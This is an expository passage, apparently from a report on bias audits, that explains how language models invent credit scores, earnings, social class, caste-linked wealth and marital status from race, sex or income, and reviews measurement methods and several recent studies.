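Even a real credit score predicts repayment imprecisely. Lenders call scores from 601 to 660 "near prime", which would include Renee's 608. Albanesi and Vamossy trained a machine learning model on credit reports that predicted defaults more accurately than the standard score, and it moved 70 percent of near-prime borrowers into another risk category. Of all near-prime borrowers, about 38 percent moved down to subprime and 28 percent moved up to prime. A score that a language model guesses from race is even less informative, because it isn't based on the person's payment record.

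### Three measures of a gap

An auditor can compare profiles in at least three ways. The simplest is the difference between groups in the output:

G = Ȳ(A) − Ȳ(B)

Ȳ(A) is the average value, such as a credit score, that the model gives to profiles from group A. G shows that the model associates a trait with a group, but not whether the association is accurate.

Another measure is the distance from population figures:

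D(A) = Ȳ(A) − μ(A)

Here μ(A) is the real average for group A. An average can be correct even if every profile is identical, so the auditor should compare the whole distribution as well. For a field with separate categories, one common formula is:

D(A) = ½ × Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

The share of group A's profiles in category k is p(k), the real share is q(k), and the sum covers all categories. The distance is 0 if the shares match in every category and 1 if no category contains both profiles and real people. In the earlier temperature example, 60 percent of group A's profiles should have scored above 700 but 69 percent did, so the distance is 0.09.

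The difference within matched pairs isolates the effect of one attribute:

M = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(A) − Yᵢ(B)]

For each of n prompts, the auditor records the value the model gives when the person is described as a member of group A, then subtracts the value it gives when the person is described as a member of group B. The auditor then averages these differences across the n prompts. Each prompt needs many runs because the model's answers vary by chance.

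Suppose a model gives white profiles an average score of 720 and Black profiles an average of 580, so G is 140 points. The real means are 719 and 621, so the white profiles are 1 point too high and the Black profiles 41 points too low, and the model exaggerates the real gap by 42 points. The auditor then supplies the same job, income and payment record each time, changes only the race, and finds that M is 15 points. Most of the 140-point gap would then seem to come from the jobs and incomes the model invented.

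M therefore depends considerably on which fields the pair supplies. If the pair leaves job and income blank, M includes any effect that race has through them. Supplying those fields removes that effect, so M shows only what race adds beyond them. Either version is valid, but an audit that reports a small M should state which fields it held constant.

These measures can give different results for the same model. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of people whose race, gender or age was either stated or hinted at by a name. They distinguish "stereotype bias", a consistent association between a trait and a group, from "deviation bias", a difference from real-world proportions. When race was stated, GPT-4o mini described almost everyone as liberal. The difference between racial groups was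 close to zero, but the profiles were far from the real electorate. Command R+ did associate race with politics, describing 60 percent of white people and no Black people as conservative. GPT-4o mini associated race with religion instead, describing 98 percent of Asian people as Buddhist.

Each racial group in that study had only 50 profiles per model, and the models date from 2024. The percentages are therefore less useful for describing current systems than for showing that an audit with one measure can miss a problem. In the occupational personas that van der Linden and colleagues collected, most models gave men and women the same median salary, although the real workforce has a pay gap. Those salaries would do well on a measure of the difference between groups but poorly on a measure of the distance from population figures.

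None of these measures captures the wording of a description or how harmful and realistic readers find an inference. Researchers have to compare the words themselves to study wording, and ask people to rate inferences for harm and realism.

### Lift

Lift measures how strongly two traits go together in a set of profiles. It is the number of times more often they occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

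lift = P(X and Y) / (P(X) × P(Y))

Suppose a model writes 1,000 profiles with the following results.

| | Divorced | Not divorced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Higher income | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

If income and divorce were unrelated, 24 of the 200 low-income people (12 percent) would be divorced. The model made 60 of them divorced, so the lift is 60 / 24 = 2.5. The formula gives the same result: 0.06 / (0.20 × 0.12) = 2.5. A lift of 1 means no association, and a lift below 1 means that the traits occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated.

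Divorce and low income may well go together in the real population, so a lift of 2.5 does not prove stereotyping. If the real lift were 1.5, the model would be exaggerating a genuine pattern, and if it were 2.5, the model would be reproducing it. Lift can also be misleading when a trait is very common or very rare. Nearly everyone in GPT-4o mini's profiles was liberal, so the lift between being liberal and any race would be about 1. If an auditor expects one person with some combination of traits and finds three, the lift is 3, but the excess could easily be due to chance.

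Lift is the same in both directions, which is convenient but can hide a difference between the percentages behind it. In this example, 30 percent of low-income people are divorced and 50 percent of divorced people have a low income. Both comparisons give a lift of 2.5, although a reader would probably react differently to the two percentages.

### Which standard should a profile meet?

People who want a model to avoid stereotypes may want different things. Some want its profiles to match the population, so that generated Black and white Americans differ as much as real ones do. Others want it to treat groups alike, so that changing a profile's race changes nothing else in it. Still others are stricter and want it to infer nothing about an individual from group membership, leaving a field blank when it has no evidence about that person.

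A model can both match the population and treat groups alike unless the real groups differ. Bakker and colleagues report that men and women have almost identical average credit scores: 719 for both among white Americans, and 620 for men and 622 for women among Black Americans. A model can therefore match those figures while treating the sexes alike. But because the gap between white and Black Americans is 98 points, a model that matches the real scores has to treat the two races differently.

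It makes sense for generated profiles to match real group differences when they stand in for a population, as in survey simulations and software tests. Suppose a bank uses generated customers to test whether a new lending rule would reject more Black applicants than white ones. If the generated customers have the same credit scores in both groups, the test could easily miss a difference that would appear with real applicants.

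One objection to matching profiles to today's figures is that it also copies the inequality behind them. Wang, Brignac and colleagues warn that relying only on real data may amplify social bias, but add that without such data it is hard to tell a representative answer from a biased one. A supporter of matching could reply that leaving inequality out of test data makes it harder to detect.

A more practical difficulty is deciding which population to match. Black Americans as a whole average 621, but those aged 35 to 42, Renee's age group, average 601. Black Americans whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income average about 661, which is the average for white Americans whose parents were at the 25th percentile. The same woman could belong to all three groups of Black Americans. The sources above have no figure for divorced Black women, so they give a model no average to match for the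 combination of all three fields.

Treating groups alike makes more sense when a model assesses or describes a person from their records. If two applicants have the same payment history, their race should not change the summary. A lender interested only in prediction might still predict more accurately by adding race, because credit scores understate the average difference in risk between groups. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61 percent of Black, 47 percent of white and 39 percent of Asian Americans fell at least 90 days behind on payments during the next four years.

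American law forbids lenders to lower Black applicants' credit scores because of their race. Doing so might improve the average prediction, but it would also penalise people whom the score already underrates. Bakker and colleagues found that, among people who did not fall behind on payments in the following four years, Black Americans had scores 71 points lower on average than white Americans. Even among people with no late payment from 1997 to 2020, the gap was about 13 points.

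In *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, Horwich (2026) describes these findings as two conflicting forms of bias. One seems to favour groups that fall behind more often, and the other disadvantages reliable members of the same groups. A small invented example shows why no imperfect score can remove both when repayment rates differ.

Suppose a score has only two values, high and low, and in both groups 90 percent of high scorers and 50 percent of low scorers repay their loans. Group A has 80 high scorers and 20 low scorers, while group B has 40 and 60. In group A, 82 people repay, and 72 of them (88 percent) had a high score. In group B, 66 people repay, but only 36 of them (55 percent) had a high score. Someone who repays is much less likely to have had a high score in group B, even though each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups. Raising the scores of people in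 group B who will repay would fix this, but nobody knows in advance who they are.

The strictest standard, inferring nothing from group membership, suits profiles of real people. It differs from treating groups alike. A model that wrote "has struggled since the divorce" about every divorced applicant would treat the races alike but would still make an unsupported claim about each applicant. So would a model that gave everyone without a credit report a credit score of 690.

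This standard can make a persona less useful to a designer, who needs details. Critics can also argue that nearly every inference about a person relies on some group. Estimating Renee's income from her job, for example, treats her as a typical billing clerk. The best answer is probably to separate evidence about the person from facts about people like her. Her payslip is evidence of her income, while the usual pay for her occupation gives only a guess, even if it is a better guess than one based on race.

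For a real applicant, it seems best for the model to infer nothing, since a blank field can prompt someone to check the file, while a plausible invention may go unnoticed. Matched pairs of files that differ only in race can then show whether race still affects the summary. For a large set of personas, matching the population is more useful, provided the set also reproduces the spread of credit scores and includes divorced Black women with a score of 800. A single persona can't represent a distribution, so a designer who needs only one should choose the credit score instead of leaving it to the model.

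## What models invent about money and marriage from race, sex and caste

No known study has measured the credit scores that language models invent for people of different races. Recent audits of lending prompts include the score in the prompt. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), every loan applicant has a credit score of 680 and the same income, savings and payment record. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) takes its mortgage applicants' scores from 20 bands and gives both applicants in a matched pair the same score. These audits can show how a model judges a given score, but not what score it would invent.

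The closest evidence concerns other details that models invent, such as earnings, wealth, social class and marital status. It comes from three separate audits of survey answers, short descriptions, and financial advice in India. The audit in India varied caste instead of race.

### The default profile

In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, Bombieri and Rospocher (2025) told four models to act as a person living in the United States and fill in a survey "with your personal information". The 13 multiple-choice questions came from the Census Bureau and two polling organisations and covered age, sex, gender, marital status, citizenship, race, education, type of employer, industry, working hours, earnings, disability and life satisfaction. Each model filled in the survey 200 times at a temperature of 1, in a new conversation each time.

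All 800 questionnaires described a white, native-born American without a disability. The typical respondent was 30 to 34, had at least a bachelor's degree, worked full-time for a private company in a professional or managerial industry, and earned $50,000 or more. Every respondent was either married or had never married, and GPT-4o mini made all of its respondents married. None was Black or divorced, as Renee Walker is.

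| Model | Different questionnaires out of 200 | Sex | Usual earnings | Average life satisfaction, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | Mostly female | $50,000 to $64,999 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | Mixed | $50,000 to $64,999 | 7.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | Mostly female | $75,000 to $99,999 | 8.00 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 75 | Mostly male | $100,000 or more | 8.06 |

Gemma produced only seven different questionnaires, repeating each one about 29 times on average. Real Americans rate their life satisfaction at 5.96 on average, well below every model's average, and no model gave a low rating.

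Bombieri and Rospocher suggest that such low variety may mean the model has a well-established internal picture of an American. Post-training could have the same effect, because it makes outputs collapse towards the typical case, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The default race also depends on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 made almost every housekeeper Hispanic in the occupational audit by van der Linden and colleagues, but here a version of it made everybody white. A job title seems to carry racial associations that replace the model's default.

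The order of the answer options may also have contributed to the default. In the published prompt, "White", "Now married", "Native", employment at a private company and "35 or more hours per week" are each listed first. Bombieri and Rospocher had the models write out each answer in full because earlier research had found that models can favour particular option labels, but a model could still pick the first option more often. Order can't explain the whole default, since the usual answers on age, education, industry and earnings come further down their lists.

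The race question has no Hispanic option, because the census asks about Hispanic origin separately. A Hispanic respondent could answer "White", and the questionnaire wouldn't show that they were Hispanic.

The models' answers differed significantly from US population figures on every question. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because the age options start at "Under 5 years", an implausible age for someone answering a survey about their job. The absence of anyone divorced, widowed, disabled or foreign-born is harder to justify.

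A more recent study suggests that newer models also lack variety. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models answer two US social surveys as people with given demographic traits. They treated each person's complete set of answers as a point and measured how far each real respondent was from the nearest generated one. All six models left real respondents without a close match. In the main tests, the models did worse than a simple program that drew each answer separately from the real frequencies, even though that program ignores connections between answers.

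### Adding race, sex or disability to the survey

Bombieri and Rospocher then repeated the survey with one sentence added near the start of the prompt, identifying the respondent as an Asian person, an African American person, a white person, a man, a woman or a person with a disability. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so the comparisons are matched. The model still invented the respondent's education and occupation.

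Most of the models gave white respondents higher earnings than Black and Asian respondents, and men higher earnings than women, but Gemini gave Asian respondents the highest earnings of the three racial groups. The models mostly placed Black respondents in education or health care, and white and often Asian respondents in the professional and managerial category. The survey asks about industry before earnings, so a model may have lowered Black respondents' pay to suit the industry it had just picked. Running the survey with the industry already filled in would show how much of the earnings gap remains.

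Race had less effect on marital status. The models usually described white respondents and men as married, as in the default, while OLMo described a high share of people in most groups as never married. Divorce appeared only when the prompt mentioned a disability. The models therefore did not tend to portray Black people as divorced, but they also never produced a divorced Black person from race alone. A user who supplies both facts, as on Renee's form, is asking for that missing combination.

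Disability changed more answers than race or sex did. Disabled respondents were older and less educated, worked fewer hours, earned much less and tended to be divorced. Gemma gave them an average life satisfaction of 4.3. The models made nearly all of them women, although about half of disabled Americans are men. Marital breakdown is more common in some studies of households affected by disability, often because of financial strain or a lack of support, but Bombieri and Rospocher point out that this finding is not universal.

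In the generated profiles, Asian respondents were often naturalised rather than native-born citizens. When the prompt specified only sex, the respondent was always white.

The paper marks many of these shifts as statistically significant, but they aren't necessarily large. Because the default answers vary so little, even a small change can be significant. If all 200 default questionnaires give the same answer to a question, six different answers among another group's 200 questionnaires (3 percent) are enough to count as significant at the usual 5 percent level under the test the paper uses for these comparisons. The survey also records earnings in bands, with a single band for $100,000 and above, so it can't give a precise gap in dollars.

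### Social class and occupation by race

A model has more freedom when it describes someone in prose than when it fills in a survey. Wang and colleagues studied stereotype bias and deviation bias in such descriptions, covering politics and religion as well. They asked for a 200-word description followed by a list of attributes, which included an occupation and a choice of lower, middle or upper class. Some prompts stated the person's race, as in "a Hispanic man", while others gave only a first name, such as Juan.

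The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+, their developers' flagships in August 2024 and now well out of date. The temperature was 0.7.

Each cell below gives the percentage of upper-class profiles, then the percentage of lower-class profiles. The remainder were middle class or, for Claude, refusals.

| Model | Race in the prompt | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
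|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Stated | All refused | 42 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Name only | 38 / 4 | 14 / 12 | 28 / 0 | 42 / 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Stated | 6 / 0 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 38 | 12 / 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Name only | 0 / 44 | 6 / 50 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Stated | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Name only | 0 / 4 | 8 / 16 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
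| Command R+ | Stated | 90 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 24 / 0 | 62 / 0 |
| Command R+ | Name only | 20 / 0 | 22 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 42 / 0 |

When race was stated, the models differed in the social classes they assigned. Command R+ made 90 percent of white people upper class, compared with 60 percent of Black people and 24 percent of Hispanic people. GPT-4o mini made almost everyone middle class but put 38 percent of Hispanic people in the lower class. Llama made everyone middle class except a few Asian people.

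When the prompt mentioned no race, Command R+ described 82 percent of people as upper class, which was closer to its figure for white people than to its figure for any other group. When the prompt said that the person was Hispanic, the share fell by 58 percentage points.

The same model could also give very different results depending on whether the prompt stated a person's race or gave only a name. Command R+ made 90 percent of white people upper class when their race was stated but only 20 percent when it had just a name, and the gap between Black and white people disappeared. GPT-4o mini put no white people in the lower class when their race was stated, but 44 percent of people with white names. An audit that stated race could reach the opposite conclusion from one that used names.

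Occupations varied even more than class. When given a race, GPT-4o mini made 92 percent of Asian people software engineers, and 64 percent of Black people and 48 percent of Hispanic people community organisers. It made most white people software engineers, marketing managers or teachers. Llama made 74 percent of Black people and the same share of Hispanic people teachers, and 46 percent of Asian people dentists. In Command R+'s profiles, law was the most common occupation for white, Black and Hispanic people, and the share of lawyers was higher among Black and Hispanic people than among white people.

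These associations were much weaker for names. Only 6 percent of GPT-4o mini's profiles with Asian names were of software engineers, and social work was the most common job for both white and Asian names. But an older audit, *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), found occupational stereotypes from names alone in résumés written by GPT, which gave computing roles to Asian men and service jobs to Black and Hispanic women. Names may influence jobs more in résumés than in general descriptions because résumés consist mostly of jobs.

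*Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions, measured how aggressive or submissive personas were. The effects of race varied considerably across the models it tested, which include GPT-5-nano and Qwen 3.5-9B, but the effects of gender and income were very similar. GPT-5-nano showed almost no racial differences in aggression, though income still had a clear effect. The study suggests that developers may have targeted racial differences specifically. If so, a newer model that treats racial groups alike could still stereotype people by class.

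### Refusals and small samples

Claude refused every request for a profile of a white person or a Black man and nearly every request for one of an Asian woman, but only 4 percent of requests about Hispanic people. These refusals distort the comparison of the profiles it did write.

Wang and colleagues report that Claude made 42 percent of Black people upper class, compared with 8 percent of Asian people. But all 25 of the Black people it described were women, and 25 of the 26 Asian people were men. Of the 25 Black women, 21 were upper class and 20 were neurosurgeons. In a separate test that specified a woman but not her race, only 6 percent of Claude's profiles were upper class and none described a neurosurgeon. Mentioning that a woman was Black therefore seems to have raised her status dramatically, perhaps because training had pushed the model away from negative stereotypes. The resulting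 picture of Black women is flattering but still uniform.

With only 50 requests per racial group, two percentages near 50 have to differ by about 20 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, and many of the gaps in the table are smaller. Wang and colleagues mention that Claude made 12 percent of people with Black names lower class and only 4 percent of people with white names, and suggest that the training data may more often portray Black people as poor. But this is a difference between six profiles and two, which could easily happen by chance. When the prompt stated race, GPT-4o mini made 19 of 50 Hispanic people lower class and none of the white people, which is much stronger evidence of a difference.

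The paper's significance tests don't settle this, because they compare each group with the real population and not with another racial group.

### Names that hint at more than race

Llama made 24 percent of people with white names rabbis, and Command R+ made 16 percent. Wang and colleagues list these results among the models' occupational associations by race, but the names themselves are a more likely cause. The four models described 72 to 82 percent of people with white names as Jewish, but they never described anyone as Jewish when the prompt stated that the person was white.

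The study used the five "most ethnically specific" male and female names for each group. Names common among white Americans are often common in other groups too, so the most distinctive white names tend to be those used mainly within a small community. The white list probably consisted largely of traditional Jewish names. It may be reasonable for a model to infer from such a name that a person is Jewish, but the name doesn't imply that the person is a rabbi.

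The other lists may have had a similar problem. The models made 40 to 50 percent of people with Black names Muslim, but almost none of the people whom the prompt described as Black. The class results for names therefore mix the effects of race and religion, and perhaps of recent immigration. They can't show what a model would infer from a name like Renee Walker.

Each group also had only ten names, and the models wrote five profiles for each name. If a name strongly suggests a rabbi, all five profiles may repeat that association, so an auditor learns less from these 50 profiles than from 50 profiles with different names. Using more names from each group, and more common ones, would make the test fairer.

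### Starting wealth by sex and caste in India

The most direct evidence about money comes from the largest of these audits, *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026). It collected 31,734 responses from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced several times. Each prompt described an imaginary Indian person seeking financial advice. The model gave advice and estimated the person's wealth, monthly income and savings, both now and after following the advice. There were no real figures for these people, so the model invented every amount.

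The profiles came in matched pairs that differed only in sex. One set varied age, education, employment and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. Another added caste, and another named one of 777 districts. Mahajan added up wealth, monthly income and savings to get each person's total resources.

| Set of profiles | Responses | Ages | Men's lead in average starting resources | Men's lead in median starting resources |
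|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,404 | 13 ages from 18 to 70 | 60.1% | 8.0% |
| With caste | 7,020 | 13 ages from 18 to 70 | 69.9% | 0% |
| With district | 23,310 | 25 only | 2.5% | 0% |

In the basic set, women started with an average of 165,400 rupees and men with 264,700. Savings differed by 69.0 percent and monthly income by 17.8 percent. The medians were only 25,000 and 27,000 rupees, so a relatively small number of very wealthy profiles produced most of the gap.

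Those profiles were mostly of older people. At 70, men had 54.2 percent more than women. At 18, 25 and 30, they had between 3.6 and 5.7 percent less, although differences that small could be due to chance. The 70-year-olds are one of 13 age groups but account for about 28 percent of the total gap in rupees. It is fairer to say that GPT-4o gave older men far more wealth than older women, and gave young men and women roughly equal amounts.

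The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain, because another set of averages in the same paper implies a lead for men of about 48 percent, not 60.1 percent.

Age also undermines the paper's conclusion about districts. Mahajan reports that naming a district reduces the gap in starting resources from 60.1 to 2.5 percent, and infers that the model relies more on gender when it lacks geographic information. But everyone in the district set was 25, and among the 25-year-olds in the basic set, men already had 3.6 percent less than women. Women's average resources also fell from 165,400 rupees in the basic set to 23,000 in the district set, which makes sense if the district set contains no older people. The comparison therefore doesn't show that naming a district reduces the gap, which would require comparing the same ages with and without a district.

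A difference in projected income is more convincing because it appears at every age the paper reports. GPT-4o gave young men and women similar starting incomes but projected higher incomes for the men after they followed the advice. In the basic set, men's projected monthly income was 16.8 percent higher than women's at 18, 12.3 percent at 25, 10.1 percent at 30 and 34.3 percent at 70. In the district set, 25-year-old men started with 7.5 percent more income than women and ended with 19.4 percent more.

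Caste had a large effect on starting resources. Indian official statistics divide people into Scheduled Castes (groups once treated as untouchable), Scheduled Tribes (mostly indigenous communities), Other Backward Classes (a broad category of disadvantaged groups) and General (everyone else). The figures below compare profiles with the same sex, age, education, employment and location.

| Group | Starting resources compared with General | Resources after the advice compared with General |
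|---|---|---|
| Other Backward Classes | 57,000 rupees less | 72,600 rupees less |
| Scheduled Castes | 87,500 rupees less | 114,000 rupees less |
| Scheduled Tribes | 86,800 rupees less | 113,100 rupees less |
| Caste not given | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The gap between General category and Scheduled Caste profiles was mostly in wealth. Monthly income differed by only about 2,400 rupees, but General profiles had 94.5 percent more starting wealth among men and 75.1 percent more among women.

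When the prompt omitted caste, GPT-4o gave the person about as much money as someone from the General category. This resembles the white default in the American survey, where the model also defaulted to the advantaged group. For employment, however, it defaulted to the disadvantaged group. People whose employment the prompt omitted had an average income of about 1,000 rupees a month, compared with 37,000 for people described as employed, so GPT-4o treated most of them as having no job.

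The advice changed along with the numbers. Advice for 34.0 percent of General profiles mentioned government schemes, compared with 70.7 percent for Scheduled Caste profiles and 74.1 percent for Scheduled Tribe profiles. Some Indian schemes are meant for these groups, so that may be useful. The mentions of family are harder to justify. In the district set, 8.9 percent of the advice to women contained terms such as "husband", "parents" or "dependents", compared with 1.9 percent of the advice to men. Everyone was 25, and the profiles did not include marital status.

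Mahajan argues that the direction of the estimates is plausible, since Indian surveys also find more wealth among men, older people and the General category. The estimates also correlate strongly with economic output per person across states. That supports the ranking of states but doesn't show that the gaps between castes are the right size. Even accurate averages would not justify the advice, because the model could ask a real user about their savings.

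Two other results in the paper need a baseline. The advice to a man and a woman in the same pair had an average similarity of 0.44, on a scale where 1 means identical wording, and a second model labeled over 90 percent of pairs as biased. The program sent each prompt to GPT-4o only once. Two answers to the same prompt would also differ, and without such pairs it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in wording comes from sex.

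### How to measure invented credit scores

Some models might plausibly invent lower credit scores for Black people than for white people, since several models gave Black survey respondents lower earnings and GPT-4o varied wealth sharply with caste. But a model might treat credit scores differently from earnings or wealth. The class results also differ so much between models that the direction of any credit score gap could differ too.

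The missing test would be fairly simple. An auditor would ask for a credit score using matched pairs of prompts that differ only in race or marital status, once with job and income supplied and once without. The auditor would also vary the score's position on the form and include several ages, because the Indian audit shows how much a result can depend on age.

The number of profiles depends on the size of the gap that the auditor wants to detect. Under the usual convention of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent significance level, the number for each group is roughly:

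n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of scores within a group, and δ is the smallest gap that matters. With a standard deviation of 90 points, detecting a 15-point gap takes about 565 profiles per group. Fifty profiles, the number Wang and colleagues used, would reliably reveal only gaps of about 50 points or more. That would be enough to detect a gap as large as the real 98-point difference between Black and white Americans, but not to tell whether the model exaggerated it slightly.

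If a model gives nearly everyone in a group the same score, the standard deviation is smaller and the auditor needs fewer repetitions. The wording of the prompt then matters more, because the auditor can measure one prompt's effect precisely by running it hundreds of times and still learn little about the next prompt a user might write.

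## What models infer from income, marital status and personality

A user can instead specify a person's income, marital status or personality and leave the model to fill in the person's demographics. If the prompt for Renee Walker's profile had given only a low income, the model would have had to invent her sex, education, origins and divorce. The largest study of such inferences uses short stories and a smaller one uses personality questionnaires, but neither gives the model a credit score.

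### Stories built on one supplied fact

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and placed that person in one of 36 situations, such as going to a concert, applying for food stamps or being in a car accident. The facts covered 79 values of 19 attributes, and the prompts were written in ten languages. Each model wrote one story per prompt, including 360 about people with a low income and 360 about people with a high income, in the same situations.

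The prompt specified about 200 words revealing many details of the character's background, and it suggested marital status, employment, housing and ethnicity, among other details. It therefore encouraged the models to invent details that an ordinary short story might leave out.

Three smaller models then read each story and filled in the main character's 19 attributes from fixed lists. If they disagreed or the story gave no clear evidence, the value became "unknown". Le Jeune and colleagues checked this step by hand on only 30 English and French stories. The extracted values matched the human reading 87 percent of the time and contradicted it 5 percent. In the remaining cases, the extracted value was "unknown" but the human reader had found one. This happened most often for marital status, in 8 of the 30 stories.

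The 19 attributes don't include race. The closest is geographic origin, which would put Black and white Americans in the same category, North America. The study therefore can't show whether a low income makes a model more likely to describe a Black person.

### The two-step test

To find out which facts go together, Le Jeune and colleagues tested each model's stories in two steps. They began with whole attributes, for example whether education varied at all with the supplied income level. They used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of seeing such an uneven table if the two attributes were unrelated, and they adjusted the results because running many tests produces false alarms. They also required a reasonably strong connection according to Cramér's V, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The minimum was:

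V = 0.3 / √d

Here d is one less than the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. Income and education each have three levels, so d is 2 and the minimum is about 0.21.

Within the attributes that passed, the team looked for specific pairs of values, such as low income and basic education. A pair counted as an association if it was significantly more common than expected and had a lift of at least 2. The baseline for lift was all stories in which the prompt supplied the same attribute, so the team compared low-income stories with stories about people at every income level, not with the real population.

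Lift is normally the same in both directions, but here it can differ because each direction uses a separate set of stories. Nine models gave Jewish people jobs in business, finance or law unusually often, and twelve described people with such jobs as Jewish unusually often.

### Low income, unemployment and wealth

The table shows the associations from Le Jeune and colleagues' full list that are closest to a credit profile. Basic education means high school at most. The last column gives the average rating from the human study described below, where 5 means people strongly agreed that the association reinforces a harmful stereotype.

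| Supplied fact | Invented fact | Models out of 23 | Lift | Average harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Low income | Insecure work | 22 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Low income | Widowed | 14 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Low income | Single | 8 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Low income | Immigrant | 6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Unemployed | Divorced or separated | 16 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Unemployed | Homeless | 15 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
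| High income | Jewish | 10 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Some of these patterns are unsurprising. People with insecure jobs often do have low incomes, and stories that ignored this would seem strange. It is harder to explain why low-income characters are so often widowed. Widowhood may be an easy source of hardship for a 200-word story, in which case the association might be weaker in a plain list of fields.

Even with a lift of 3.5, Jewish characters could be a small minority of the rich characters. If 2 percent of all characters were Jewish, for example, 7 percent of the rich ones would be. Someone who read a few stories would probably not notice the pattern, but a company that generated thousands of profiles of wealthy customers would reproduce an old antisemitic stereotype.

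The number of models that show an association also depends on the threshold. Only eight models linked low income to being single, but the other 15 may have narrowly missed the required lift of 2. In a separate analysis of each language, the team dropped this requirement and found low income associated with being a woman in eight of the ten languages (lift 1.9) and with being divorced or separated in seven (lift 1.8). Neither association appears among the harmful ones in the main analysis.

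The evidence is weaker when the prompt supplies marital status and the model invents the finances. In the main analysis, none of the associations that people rated as harmful linked a supplied divorce to income, work or housing. The only harmful association with a supplied divorce was bisexuality, in 11 models. The analysis by language found a link between divorce and unemployment in six languages. A model might still write that Renee is "rebuilding her finances since the divorce", but these results give more reason to expect a model to invent a divorce for an unemployed woman.

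The results closest to race concern origin. Three models linked low income to sub-Saharan Africa. In the analysis by language, low income was associated with a South or Central American origin in all ten languages.

The tests compare two attributes at a time, so they can't show which of a character's attributes is responsible for an association. In the English stories, 78 percent of Christian characters had a low income, 46 percent came from South or Central America and 48 percent were immigrants. Le Jeune and colleagues argue that the models associate "Christian" with a working-class Latin American immigrant, so an apparent stereotype about religion is really one about class and immigration. The same problem may affect income. If a model tends to make poor characters immigrants, it may give them a basic education because they are poor, because they are immigrants, or both.

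Models' associations also vary with the language of the prompt. About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Models linked low income with basic education in all ten, but they linked rural life with illiteracy mainly in languages that the team associates with developing countries. An audit in English would find the first link but could easily miss the second.

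Newer and more capable models did no better. Models with higher scores on a public leaderboard had a weak tendency to produce more harmful associations. Stronger models may fit more details into 200 words, which would give the tests more to detect.

### How people rated the associations

An association can have a high lift and still be harmless, such as the tendency of all 23 models to make children students. To separate the harmful associations from the harmless ones without relying on their own opinions, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people living in the UK. Each person read 50 associations, without the stories. They rated whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype on a scale from 1 to 5, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the pattern is frequent in real-world data. About eight people rated each association.

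Le Jeune and colleagues asked raters about harm and realism separately because a pattern can be both real and harmful. Most raters believed that people with low incomes tend to have less education, but they still rated the association as harmful. The team points out that repeatedly casting poor characters as badly educated can reinforce class stigma. Raters considered the link between finance jobs and being Jewish harmful but did not believe it was real. They considered the link between old age and retirement real and harmless.

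The answers about realism record only what the raters believed. The study did not compare the stories with census data, so it can't show whether models exaggerate the connection between low income and widowhood or merely repeat it.

An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Of the 784 associations in the main analysis, 118 (15 percent) met this threshold, and each model produced between 20 and 45 of them. Each association had so few raters that one or two people could decide the result. The association between low income and insecure work counted as harmful although its average rating was only 3.0. The raters must have disagreed sharply, with about half choosing 4 or 5 and most of the others choosing very low numbers.

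The paper is inconsistent about which associations count as benign. In the main analysis, every association with a median below 4 is benign, including those that raters were neutral about. In the analysis by language, an association is benign only if its median is 2 or lower, and the team leaves out those between 2 and 4. An appendix also describes the harm question as a rating of how acceptable the association is, with 5 as "fully acceptable", which would reverse the meaning of the scores. This is probably a drafting error, because the raters' instructions use the harm scale and the harmless association between children and being students has an average of 1.1.

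About 90 percent of the raters were white and 4 percent were Black, so mostly white people in Britain decided whether it is harmful to associate poverty with immigrants or Africans. Le Jeune and colleagues recruited raters from a single country to keep the ratings consistent, and they acknowledge that the panel may have missed stereotypes familiar elsewhere. Their count of harmful associations is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

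### How the models rated their own associations

The same 23 models also answered the two questions, three times for each association. Their average harm ratings correlated fairly closely with the human ones (0.62). The models rated associations involving marital status, income and employment as slightly less harmful than people did, and those involving gender as slightly more harmful. These differences were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. The team suspects that developers have focused on gender when training models to avoid stereotypes.

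Every model produced some associations that it also rated as harmful. This can happen because the rating question states the whole pattern, while a model writing a story has only that story to work on, and a single profile of a poor widow is not a stereotype. A model could therefore recognise every stereotype on the list and still approve each of its own profiles, since the problem is visible only across many of them. Similarly, GPT-4o correctly described a 70/30 distribution but could not reproduce it across separate answers.

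### Demographics from personality answers

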